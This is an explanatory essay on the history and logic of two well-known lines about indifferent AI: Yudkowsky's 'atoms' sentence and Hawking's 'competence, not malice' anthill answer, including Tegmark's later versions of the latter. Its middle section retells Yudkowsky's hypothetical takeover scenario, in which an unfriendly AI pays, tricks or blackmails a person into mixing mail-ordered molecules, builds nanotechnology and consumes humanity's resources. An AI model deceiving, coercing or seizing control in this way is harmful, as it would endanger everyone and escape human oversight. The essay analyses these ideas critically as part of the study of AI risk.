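# "The AI does not hate you" and "competence, not malice": two sentences about indifferent AI

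## The two sentences and the terms needed to read them

People explaining how an artificial intelligence could be dangerous without being evil tend to use one of two sentences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, wrote one in a book chapter he drafted in 2006. Stephen Hawking, the British physicist, wrote the other in 2015, in reply to a question from the public. Both men rejected the idea of a machine that turns on people out of hatred, but they explained the danger differently, so anyone who wants to know whether they were right has to consider each explanation separately.

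In a draft dated 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." This report calls that the atoms sentence. The draft came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that Yudkowsky had founded and that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was writing for newcomers, and in a mailing-list post quoted in Hibbard's reply, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he described the draft as the new standard introduction to "Friendly AI", his name for the work of building an AI with good motives. The draft was published in 2008 as a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes.

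"The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit's r/science forum. The archived copy, Hawking's *Science AMA Series* (posted again in 2023), dates his answers to 8 October 2015. In the text reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), he went on to say that a superintelligent AI will be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that people are in trouble if those goals do not match theirs. He gave the example of an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants, but there is an anthill in the valley that the project will flood, and so "too bad for the ants". In this report, "the competence line" means the remark about malice and competence together with the anthill example. Hawking was then director of research at Cambridge University's Centre for Theoretical Cosmology (Fortune, 2015), a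 famous scientist writing outside his own field. He was answering a teacher of AI whose classes kept ending in what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation", after the films about killer robots.

### Skill and goals

Hawking's example and the scenario around Yudkowsky's sentence both require a superintelligence. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1997 described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom, according to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. A pocket calculator is better than any human at long multiplication, but it isn't a superintelligence because it can only do arithmetic. In *Superintelligent* (2016), Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a mind that outdoes all humans by a wide margin in every kind of mental task, or at least performs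 perfectly where nobody could do better. His example of the exception is noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence can't beat a competent child because perfect play on both sides ends in a draw.

To predict what such a mind would do with its abilities, one also needs to know its goal, meaning the state of affairs it steers towards. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict with confidence where the car will end up because he knows the friend's goal. A goal in this minimal sense need not come with any feeling, since even a thermostat set to 20 degrees has one.

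How accurately a mind predicts does not determine what it steers toward. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue this in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two minds that start from the same information will converge on the same predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to check the predictions against. Nothing similar makes their goals converge. Two taxi drivers who know a city equally well will agree about the traffic on the ring road at five o'clock, even if one is driving to the station and the other to the hospital.

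Optimisation is the search for the action or arrangement that scores highest on some measure. A phone does this when it compares many routes and picks the fastest. LessWrong's *Optimization* adds that such a process moves the world into states that would rarely arise by chance. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange its atoms would make a working car, and the designers had to find one of them. They did not find the best possible car, so the Corolla is optimised but not optimal, and the same will presumably be true of anything an AI makes.

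Optimisation does not require a mind. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without one, and Yudkowsky, some pages before the atoms sentence, observes that natural selection is not friendly, "nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone". The idea that something can be deadly without having an attitude towards its victims is an old one in biology, and infectious bacteria are an example.

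An instrumental goal is something pursued because it helps to reach another goal. For example, nearly everyone planning a long drive wants petrol because they need it to get there. Hawking explained the idea in two other answers in the same session, crediting the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He said an extremely intelligent AI would probably come to seek survival and resources whatever its final goal was, since both raise the chance of reaching it.

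Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people want or value. A satnav set to "shortest route" shows a small failure of alignment when it sends a driver towing a caravan up a farm track, because it follows his setting exactly but doesn't give him the route he wanted. Hawking's phrase was that the AI's goals might not be "aligned with ours", which leaves open whose goals count as ours. That question hardly arises in the extreme case he had in mind, because almost nobody would want to be flooded.

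### Care, indifference and malice

A builder makes the remaining terms easier to pin down. He plans to put up a house in a meadow where rabbits live, and he has several possible plans. Suppose that he gives each plan a score,

score = H + w × R,

where H stands for how good and how cheap the house turns out, R for how well the rabbits fare, and w for the weight that he gives to the rabbits. If w is above zero, he cares about them. If w is zero, he is indifferent: their fate does not enter the calculation. If w is below zero, he counts their suffering as a gain, and that is malice, wanting someone harmed for the sake of the harm.

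The builders differ in what they would pay to harm or spare the rabbits. Suppose a plan that goes round the warren costs £200,000, a plan that goes through it costs £199,999, and both produce the same house. The indifferent builder, who would pay nothing either to harm the rabbits or to spare them, digs up the warren to save £1. A builder who would pay even £2 to keep the rabbits alive goes round it. The malicious builder would go through the warren even if that plan were more expensive, as long as the extra cost was less than the harm was worth to him.

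An indifferent builder won't always destroy the warren. If going round it saves a pound, the builder goes round, and the rabbits survive by luck. A builder who cares about the rabbits may still kill them, because someone who values the warren at £500 will dig it up when the detour costs £5,000. Yudkowsky's AI, which neither hates nor loves, gives people a weight of exactly zero, but Hawking's engineer could be rather fond of ants and still want the reservoir more.

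### Three kinds of harm

The weight describes what the builder cares about. It leaves open how the rabbits come to die, and here there are three cases.

If the builder wants the harm for itself, he kills the rabbits because he hates them, even though the house does not require it. If he accepts the harm as a means, he traps them for hair to bind the plaster, or gasses the warren because the burrows would undermine his foundations. If the harm is an unnoticed side effect, a man in a digger levels the bank and fills in the burrows without looking at them.

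We can tell these cases apart by asking what the builder would lose if every rabbit got out alive and settled in the next field. The rabbit-hater would lose what he was after. The plasterer would lose the rabbit hair and have to buy some. The man in the digger would lose nothing and would not know that anything had happened. The builder worried about his foundations would also lose nothing, but he belongs with the plasterer because he chooses killing as the cheapest way to clear the ground.

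By this test, the atoms sentence, read literally, describes harm as a means, because an AI that takes people apart for their atoms would lose something if they escaped. In the anthill example, as in the digger example, the harm is a side effect, because the dam would work just as well if the ants all left beforehand. Hawking's engineer may know that the anthill is there, but the ants' death is still a side effect because the plan does not depend on it.

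The difference between not knowing about a harm and not caring about it matters a good deal in the case of AI. If a man operating a digger likes rabbits, telling him about the burrows in his path saves them. If he is indifferent to rabbits, he keeps digging. A superintelligence would almost certainly notice that people live on the planet it is rearranging, so the side effects to worry about would be ones it knew about and disregarded, and a warning would not prevent them.

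Later statements by Yudkowsky and his colleagues draw on both routes. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) has a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice". In it, the danger comes from scarce resources rather than from a robot rebellion in which machines come to resent their low status as a primate might. The AIs harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for their own purposes, and people die because they needed some of it, not because the AIs want their atoms. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In an interview reported in Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky allowed for both routes, saying that something very powerful and indifferent tends to wipe you out "on purpose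 or as a side effect". He is describing an indifferent system, so "on purpose" must mean that the killing serves some other goal, as it does for the plasterer.

Everyday words blur these lines, and so does some of the policy literature. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes two cases. In the first, a model takes a harmful action because it advances an assigned or learned objective, which researchers have seen in experiments. In the second, a model has "persistent malign objectives", which the guide says researchers have not shown in any deployed frontier model. The guide defines a malign objective as a durable one that is fundamentally incompatible with human safety or control. An AI determined to cover the Earth in solar panels would meet that definition, yet it could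 bear nobody any ill will. "Malign" here describes what an objective leads to and doesn't imply malice, which is about what someone wants.

### A motive and a condition

In Yudkowsky's sentence, a machine with no feelings about people has a motive to hurt them because their matter is useful to it. He spelled this out in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. In the passage that Caplan (2016) quotes, the AI is a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. For this AI, leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, which is what one gives up by not putting a thing to its best other use. It gives up the paperclips it could have made from that person's atoms. The first half of the atoms sentence establishes that the AI gives people zero weight, and the second half supplies its reason to act. Without the second half, the sentence would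 contain no threat, because many things neither hate nor love people and leave them alone.

Hawking says harm becomes likely when an AI has great skill and the wrong goal. In the competence line, he does not explain why the wrong goal would bring an AI into conflict with people, when it might pursue its projects somewhere else. He illustrates the reason with the anthill example, in which the reservoir and the ants need the same valley.

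Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms gives the AI a motive but doesn't mention its power, although the passage around it is mostly about power. A weak AI could have every reason to want your atoms and no means of getting them. Hawking's opening words mention competence but not goals, and competence alone doesn't imply danger. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake: a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, therefore the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to bake them. Hawking brings in goals in his next sentence, so the fallacy arises only when his opening is read alone. Yudkowsky also warns that splitting a mind into capability and motive is "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one", a habit carried over from thinking about humans.

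Hawking and Yudkowsky agree more than their two sentences suggest. Elsewhere in the session, Hawking wrote that an AI's pursuit of survival and resources could cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away, which comes close to the motive Yudkowsky gives the AI. Still, people mostly encounter each sentence on its own, and read that way the two are open to different objections. Evidence that human bodies make poor raw material would be a good reply to the atoms sentence taken literally, but not to Hawking, whose ants were never useful to anyone. A reliable way to give an AI the goals people intend would answer both. Hawking's condition, that the AI's goals conflict with ours, is also broader than Yudkowsky's, because it would cover a hateful AI too. He must therefore mean that malice is unnecessary for disaster, or unlikely, not that it would be harmless.

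The two sentences raise questions about how each man came to his wording, what happened to it once other people quoted, shortened and combined the two, and whether anyone was really making the mistake the men set out to correct. The harder questions concern the argument itself. An indifferent builder spares the warren whenever the detour is cheaper, so indifference alone doesn't show that a superintelligence would destroy people, and the argument has to specify how much more is needed. Neither sentence covers a person who intends to do harm with a perfectly obedient AI.

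## Where the sentence about atoms came from

Nearly eight years before he wrote the atoms sentence, Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligences that take people apart for their atoms. At the time, he thought a superintelligence might be right to do this, and he wanted people to build one as soon as possible.

### Spare atoms

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for the Singularity, an idea he took from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge used the term for the moment when something more intelligent than people comes into existence, after which nobody can extrapolate from the past. In *Sites* (1996), a post announcing two new web pages, Yudkowsky offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He was sure at the time that superintelligences, which he called Powers, would be ethical, and concluded that he would survive and become one of them.

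On 7 September 1998 Yudkowsky, then eighteen, posted *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) to the Extropians list, a mailing list for people with very high hopes for technology. He wrote that he still expected the Powers to be ethical but was "no longer sure that this precludes taking us apart for spare atoms". This is the earliest dated use of the image found so far, though there may well be older ones. He had previously assumed that a superintelligence would get rid of people only if they threatened it. Now he thought that "simple efficiency may require it".

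Most of the atoms sentence is already there, since the Powers have no quarrel with anyone and simply have a use for the material. But he drew a very different conclusion from it. He said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the whole human race, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He added that his dedication to the Singularity was fairly unaffected by whether the probabilities involved were 0 or 90 per cent.

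That sounds deranged, but there was an argument behind it. Ten years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed how he had reasoned in 1997. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, no outcome is better than any other, so that possibility can't count for or against anything one might do. In symbols,

expected gain from building a superintelligence = p × G + (1 − p) × 0,

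where p is the probability that life has a meaning and G is how much better it would be, in that case, to build a superintelligence than not to. As long as p is above zero, its size makes no difference to the decision, which depends only on whether G is positive. Yudkowsky took it to be positive because people had argued about the meaning of life for so long without settling it that they evidently needed a cleverer mind to do it for them.

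He also had an answer to the objection that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He reasoned that if life has a meaning, the superintelligence will have found it, so if it then wipes us out, doing so must be right, and if life has no meaning, wiping us out isn't wrong either.

The weak point is the assumption that any mind that works out what it should do will necessarily do it, which Yudkowsky says he did not even think to write down. Without that assumption, a superintelligence could fully understand what is good for people and still use their atoms for something else, and G could be an enormous loss. Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't fully trust his reconstruction, but it fits what he wrote in 1998, including the remark about probabilities.

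### Four possible fates

Another of his 1998 essays, *Singularity Analysis*, makes the argument more carefully. Yudkowsky distinguished four cases by asking whether superintelligences would still need atoms or have to economise on anything, whether they would consider humans valuable, and, if so, whether they would upgrade people by force.

| | It values people | It does not value people |
|---|---|---|
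| **It needs atoms or must economise** | People become superintelligences or stay human for ever, whichever is more efficient | People die |
| **It already has all it needs** | People become superintelligences, at once or when they are ready | It gives people all the computing capacity they want, or leaves them alone |

The atoms sentence describes the top right-hand box. In 1998 Yudkowsky did not know whether people would end up there. He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all his questions, and that they changed from month to month. The phrase was already something of a habit with him. The same essay lists ways people might go on existing alongside superintelligences, and in one of them the superintelligences "grind us up for spare atoms" but we turn out to have immortal souls.

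He was much more confident about where a superintelligence's goals would come from. He thought that as a mind grew more intelligent, it would notice that its arbitrary goals, meaning ones that a programmer had simply put in, had no justification, and would replace them with rational ones. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there is some level of intelligence beyond which the rational goals are certain to win. He rated it "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence might keep arbitrary goals. At the time, he would have thought the paperclip maximiser that he later described to Bryan Caplan was close to impossible.

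The superintelligence described in 1998 takes people apart in pursuit of goals that are in some sense correct. Yudkowsky wrote that he had once predicted ethical Powers without realising that the ultimate good might involve "rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms".

The argument in something like its modern form came from Nick Bostrom. In March 1999 Billy Brown wrote on the Extropians list that he saw little chance of the Singularity being bad for people. He argued that if an AI could improve itself as easily as Yudkowsky supposed, it would move on from nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed, and he couldn't see it being concerned about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied on 27 March, "Why not?" He argued that if the AI is better off with these atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone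 could be dead unless people have been wise enough to make sure it is ethical.

Brown felt intuitively that a very powerful being would be above such things. Bostrom pointed out that even a tiny benefit is reason enough to act if nothing counts against it, just as the indifferent builder digs up the warren to save £1. He also treated the AI's ethics as something for its makers to get right beforehand. At that point Yudkowsky still expected a superintelligence to find the right goals by itself. There is no evidence that he took his later wording from this exchange. However, he could hardly have missed a thread about his own AI, and Bostrom later co-edited the book in which the atoms sentence appeared.

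### From "something greater" to "something else"

Yudkowsky next states the idea in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which he revised on 19 April 2001. He describes what is probably the most common kind of bad future, in which superintelligences "have no particular reason to be fond of humanity" and "we get broken up into spare atoms". This roughly matches the first section's definition of indifference. But he adds that the superintelligences might be right, and that if we understood the matter as well as they did, we would agree with them and commit suicide. He thought that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, building one might still be a goal they could share. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and preferred it to dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology.

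But his doubts were growing. In 2001 he also published a long technical proposal, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In the abstract, he asks whether an AI's actions will be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". By contrasting "uncaring" with "safe", he treated indifference itself as a danger.

According to his later account in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, published on 24 September 2008, this work began as a contingency plan in case life had no meaning for a superintelligence to discover. He thinks the plan let him avoid admitting that he had been wrong. He could concede a 10 per cent chance of error, then 20 per cent, and keep hurrying to build the same machine. He had stopped believing that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, but he still meant to start programming as soon as his institute had the money.

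He gave up that plan in late 2002 or 2003. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) puts the change at about 2003, when he concluded that the likely outcome of an AI that keeps improving itself was extinction, not utopia. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates his realisation to "late 2002". Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete, which fits either date. He wrote in that 2008 essay that he had realised you could do everything you were supposed to do "and Nature was still allowed to kill you".

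In *Beyond the Reach of God*, another retrospective, he traces his mistake to a reluctance to accept that things could really turn out wrong. He had written in 1998 that he accepted the death of everyone on Earth, but only as a sacrifice for something. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* humanity dies for "something greater", and in *The Singularitarian Principles* it dies for "something better". He had not seriously considered that a programmer's mistake might kill everyone and achieve nothing of value. In the atoms sentence the AI uses people's atoms for "something else", which fits this change in his view, though the choice of words may be an accident.

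His advice changed with it. *The Singularitarian Principles* had argued that people's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible, before somebody built nanotechnology weapons. In the 2006 chapter he still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, but it had to be Friendly AI, and he insisted that somebody get it right on the first attempt, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

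### A week of couriers

The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky (2008) also offers it on his website, under a licence that lets anyone copy it if they credit him and don't change the text. The atoms sentence is in the ninth section, "Threats and promises", near the end of a story about how an AI with no body might acquire one.

A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, which is very slow compared with electronics, so Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. In one week it does about 19,200 years of thinking (he gives the figure as 19,500). At first this speed doesn't help the AI much, because it has no hands and the physical world still runs at its usual pace. It therefore looks for what he calls rapid infrastructure, a way to act on the world on a large scale at closer to its own speed.

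One route to molecular nanotechnology, which builds things by putting individual atoms where they are wanted, starts with proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape determines what it does. The AI works out how to design chains that fold into the shapes it wants. It e-mails the corresponding DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, and finds someone it can pay, trick or blackmail into mixing the contents of the vials when they arrive. The mixture forms crude molecular machinery, which the AI uses to build better machinery, and it repeats this until it has molecular nanotechnology.

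Yudkowsky guesses that all this could take about a week once the AI can solve the protein problem. Much of that week would presumably be spent waiting for deliveries, and he notes that one could perhaps pay for a faster courier. He had sketched a cruder version on the Extropians list in August 1999, when he still looked forward to it. He wrote then that an AI, a worldwide computer network and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor security would be enough, and that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic".

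Yudkowsky offers the protein route as an example, not a forecast. He calls it "strictly something I am thinking of" and says that with 19,500 years to spare he might think of something better. His main claim is that an AI would look for ways to combine its abilities, as a hacker combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer, and would try another path if one were blocked. This makes the scenario hard to refute, since a chemist who shows that the vials wouldn't work has ruled out only one path. For the same reason, the details of the vials give us little reason to believe the scenario. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most proteins, and this did not quickly lead to nanotechnology. That is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, because AlphaFold is not a general intelligence and was not designed to build anything.

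He says the AI would want nanotechnology in particular because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are a "ready supply of precise parts". The second reason explains why the famous sentence mentions atoms, which otherwise seems a strange choice. A person who wanted to use human bodies for something would think of them as meat or labour, but nanotechnology needs atoms, and a carbon atom from a person is as good as one from a lump of coal.

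Once the AI has this technology, Yudkowsky writes, it does not need "marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion", though it may have used blackmail to get there. Those are ways of dealing with people who can resist or who have something it needs from them. The AI can now rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit whatever it is optimising for. Just before the sentence about atoms, he writes that this is fatal for us unless the AI takes into account how the new arrangement affects living things and people.

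After the sentence about atoms, he returns to speed and says that by the time your neurons have finished thinking the words "I should do something", you have already lost. If it takes two seconds to think those words, a mind running a million times faster has had 23 days. But the remark is true only of an AI that can already act as quickly as it thinks. Those 23 days would not be enough for an AI that still depended on couriers, and a suspicious laboratory technician might have stopped it during that first week.

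### The sentence outside its paragraph

People who quote the atoms sentence alone leave out most of this. In the chapter, "the AI" is the one described in the previous few lines, which is not Friendly and has molecular nanotechnology. Out of context, it sounds like AI in general. "Can use" refers in the chapter to an ability that the AI has just acquired with some effort. A reader who sees the sentence on a poster has to imagine that ability, and if he is thinking of a chatbot, he will reasonably find the sentence absurd.

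The paragraph also makes it less important whether the AI wants human bodies in particular. The objection that bodies make poor raw material is weaker here, because the AI is rearranging everything in the solar system, including people, and anyone whose atoms it overlooked would still need air and a planet to stand on. The line just before the atoms sentence, about choosing the arrangement with regard to people, is less quotable but states the argument better, because it also covers harm as a side effect.

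The chapter next describes the benefits AI could bring. Yudkowsky writes that a Friendly AI with the same technology could presumably solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or by creative thinking. He expects it to deal with disease in general, including cancer. In the chapter, then, the same power could kill or cure everyone, depending on the AI's goals. When the sentence about atoms is quoted alone, readers see only the threat.

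He gave the AI in his story so much power partly because he thought a real one was likely to have it. He admitted that he had no precise theory to calculate from, but he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not. He also thought the future might depend mainly on whichever mind first crossed some threshold, as it did when humans got ahead of chimpanzees. So the AI in the story is alone and can rewrite the solar system "unopposed". If several AIs of similar strength were watching one another, or if progress were slow enough for people to react, the scenario in his paragraph would not work as written.

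Yudkowsky also calls absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption", meaning that it errs on the side of safety, as when a bridge designer allows for more lorries than will ever cross. If an AI would hurt you given magical powers, he says, its design is wrong whether or not it ever gets them. Someone who doubts that molecular nanotechnology is possible can accept this and still learn something from the story, but less than it seems to offer, because a bridge that would collapse under a thousand lorries may stand for a century with fifty on it. The assumption can show that an AI has the wrong goals, but to show that people will die as a result, one also needs the forecast that the AI will gain such power.

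Earlier in the chapter, Yudkowsky makes a more modest point with a similar rhythm when he writes that natural selection doesn't hate you but won't leave you alone. The line is in a passage warning readers not to think up reasons why an optimisation process would be friendly. He also mentions marching robot armies and a cure for cancer there, and says the task is to choose an optimisation process whose good effects one has grounds to expect, rather than to predict robot armies or a cure.

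Natural selection is a real process that has no feelings about rabbits and has killed a great many of them. Accepting this example doesn't require believing in nanotechnology or in a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours. But it is limited evidence for the sentence about atoms, because natural selection works over generations and can't plan ahead, and rabbits are still plentiful even though it has been indifferent to every creature that ever lived.

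## Where "competence, not malice" came from

Yudkowsky took eight years to arrive at the atoms sentence, and most of the steps are in his old posts. There is no such record for Hawking's line, which appeared complete in a written answer to a stranger on the internet. Two years later, most of Hawking's answer appeared in a book by another physicist, Max Tegmark, without attribution to him. The two men knew each other and had written together before, so it is hard to say whose words they were.

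### Ten weeks on Reddit

In an "Ask Me Anything" session on Reddit, a well-known person usually spends about an hour typing replies as strangers post questions. Hawking could not do this because motor neurone disease had left him almost completely paralysed. UPI reported that he wrote by picking words from a screen at about 15 a minute. The moderators of r/science therefore split his session in two. On 27 July 2015 they opened a page where people could post questions and vote for the ones they liked. Hawking was to choose from these and write answers when he could, and the moderators would post them. In a note at the top of the archived session, the moderators explain this arrangement and say they cannot yet give a date for the second half.

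According to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking on Reddit*, people could post until the morning of 4 August and left nearly 5,000 questions and comments on the first day. The AECCafe press release *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About Future Technology* put the final total at over 9,000 and said the session had become the third-largest in Reddit's history within days. Hawking spent weeks of his free time answering nine questions, and the moderators posted his replies on 8 October.

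Nokia and the magazine Wired ran the session as part of a publicity campaign. *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything* (Darrow, 2015) reported that its topic was an open letter about AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and four others founded in 2014, drafted the letter, and Hawking signed it early in 2015. The letter called for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want. Some of the most popular early questions in the session came from scientists, and many participants doubted that AI was a threat at all.

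### The teacher's question

One of the nine questions came from the teacher who kept having "The Terminator Conversation" with students. The teacher would tell them that journalists who did not understand the subject had exaggerated the danger. In the teacher's view, the real danger was that AI, like any complicated program that nobody fully understands, will do something unpredictable in an unusual situation, or "edge case". The teacher said such software has no motives, feelings or evil morality, and is "merely (ruthlessly) trying to optimize a function that we ourselves wrote ...". The teacher thought this was quite different from what most people mean by dangerous AI.

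The students argued back, citing press reports that often presented Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, as believers in "evil AI". The teacher rather enjoyed these arguments, but knew that the letter Hawking and Musk had signed contained no such claim. The teacher wanted to know how Hawking would describe his own beliefs to the class, whether those beliefs could be reconciled with the teacher's, whether it was naive to dismiss the Terminator picture, and what morals to teach students who were interested in AI.

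So the teacher had ruled out malice before Hawking replied, and feared a fault in the program instead. Hawking disagreed about the fault, but so politely that readers can miss it.

### Six sentences

Hawking's answer is 111 words long, which at 15 words a minute would take more than seven minutes to write, even without pauses. He begins "You're right", agreeing with the teacher that the media often misrepresent what people say. Hawking had some reason to complain, but he had also told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", so it is not surprising that editors illustrated the quote with a picture of a robot.

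In the next sentence, Hawking says that the real risk isn't malice but competence. He mentions malice in reply to the students, who thought he believed in evil machines. The teacher expected trouble from programs that go wrong, and Hawking replies with "competence" because he is worried about a program that works.

Hawking's claim that a superintelligent AI will be extremely good at accomplishing its goals is almost true by definition, since Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. The risk therefore depends entirely on whether the AI's goals match ours, and Hawking does not say how likely a mismatch is.

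He also doesn't explain why a conflict should go badly for us. Tegmark (2017) argues in *Friendly AI*, an extract from the same book, that a superintelligence will prevail because it is better at accomplishing its goals than we are at accomplishing ours. He suggests that anyone who wants to know what this is like should download a good chess program and try to beat it. The chess example is a little too convenient, because both sides start with the same pieces. A decent club player could beat the best program if the program had to start without its queen and both rooks, and a new AI might start with much less than people have.

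Hawking then turns to ants, and puts the reader, who is probably not "an evil ant-hater", in the place of an engineer building a dam. The dam is for green energy, so most people would not think the engineer was doing anything wrong. In a film about killer robots, the reader would imagine himself as one of the people running away, but here he has the power and can see how little thought he would give to an anthill.

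When Hawking writes "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants", he is addressing people who still have a choice. The ants had none, because they did not design the engineer. Tegmark asks you to suppose that ants did build you, much cleverer than themselves, to share their goals and help them make bigger and better anthills. He doubts that you would spend the rest of your days on anthills, and thinks you might find a way to override the urge to protect ants that they had given you. Hawking's answer concerns an AI whose goals conflict with ours, whereas in Tegmark's example the creation may stop serving the ants even though they gave it exactly the goals they intended.

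Hawking ends by asking the teacher to encourage students to think about how to ensure AI's "beneficial use" as well as how to create it. He says nothing else about morals, and never says whether the teacher was naive. "Use" is an odd word here, because people use tools, and ensuring that they use a tool well is different from ensuring that a superintelligence has the right goals. But "beneficial" was the institute's word. Tegmark summarizes the open letter as a call for the field to aim for beneficial intelligence instead of undirected intelligence.

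### Tegmark's versions

Tegmark, who teaches at MIT, was telling the ant story before Hawking's answer appeared. The journalist David Pogue interviewed him for a column in the October 2015 issue of Scientific American and published further excerpts as the magazine's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. Tegmark asks Pogue whether he would stamp on an ant on the pavement just for kicks, and Pogue says no. Tegmark then asks him to suppose that you are in charge of a big hydroelectric plant that will bring green energy to a large region, and you find an anthill in the flood zone just before you turn the water on. Tegmark says it's too bad for the ants. You don't hate them and you are not "an evil ant-killer", but your goals weren't aligned with theirs, and you were more powerful.

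Pogue's column, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* (2015), was out by 22 September, when a blogger reposted it. Since the column quotes Tegmark too, the conversation almost certainly took place before then, at least 16 days before the moderators posted Hawking's answer. This is the earliest use of the dam and the ants found so far, though a recorded talk may well contain an older one. The parts of the conversation Pogue published do not contain the contrast between malice and competence.

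Two of Tegmark's later versions are in *Life 3.0*. In the first chapter he writes that the real worry is competence rather than "malevolence", and soon afterwards he repeats Hawking's 39-word sentence about the ant-hater and the dam, leaving out only "evil" and a hyphen. The extract *Friendly AI*, which the institute posted on 29 August 2017, has the line about malice and competence with "AGI" in place of "AI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is Tegmark's term for an AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person.) The extract then repeats, word for word, Hawking's next sentence and, after a shorter mention of anthills and dams, his appeal not to put humanity in the ants' position.

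Together, the two passages contain four of the six sentences in Hawking's answer almost unchanged, or 80 of its 111 words. In the two missing sentences, Hawking addresses the teacher. Neither passage cites Hawking as the source, although just before the first one Tegmark complains about a Daily Mail headline that names Hawking.

Another version is on the Future of Life Institute's web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The page is undated, but its reading list includes talks from a 2017 conference, so somebody was still revising it that year or later. It has no named author, but Tegmark almost certainly wrote it, because a first-person sentence sympathising with roboticists whom the tabloids have demonised is also in *Life 3.0*. In a Big Think video made after the book, Tegmark returns to telling the story much as he told it to Pogue.

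| Date | Version | The contrast | The ants |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 22 September 2015 | Scientific American interview | None | You find the anthill just before you turn the water on |
| 8 October 2015 | Hawking's answer | "malice but competence" | There is an anthill in the region to be flooded |
| 2017 | Tegmark, first chapter of *Life 3.0* | "malevolence, but competence" | As in Hawking's answer, without "evil" |
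| August 2017 | Tegmark, extract from *Life 3.0* | "malice but competence" | People flood anthills without thinking twice |
| Undated, revised 2017 or later | Future of Life Institute page | "malevolence, but competence" | People don't hate ants but are more intelligent |
| Undated, after *Life 3.0* | Tegmark's video | "malice but competence" | He sees the anthill just as he is about to flood the valley |

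The spoken versions differ from the written ones in a way that affects how we judge the engineer. When Tegmark tells the story aloud, the engineer notices the anthill at the last moment. Sparing it would mean abandoning a finished dam, so he might go ahead even if he were fond of ants. In Hawking's written answer, there is just an anthill in the region to be flooded. A surveyor could have found it years earlier, when one person could have moved it in an afternoon. An engineer who floods it anyway gives the ants no weight, or too little to affect his decision.

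### Who wrote it first

The written versions must go back to a single text, because two people don't hit on the same 38 words by chance. The wording of a story normally varies between tellings. In his conversation with Pogue, Tegmark includes the dam, the ants and the moral, but hardly a sentence matches Hawking's.

Hawking may have written the phrase. His name is on the earliest known version, and UPI describes him composing his replies over several weeks. Tegmark had the answers about AI by 12 October, when he posted them on the institute's website. He could have reused the phrase in his book two years later, having forgotten where he found it.

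But there is a fair amount of evidence on the other side, including the ants. Another of Hawking's answers also resembles Tegmark's writing. Hawking says research should start today rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". The corresponding passage in *Life 3.0* refers to the night before some programmers "drinking Red Bull" switch one on. In the same answer, Hawking calls for beneficial rather than undirected AI, although he could have taken that from the letter he had signed.

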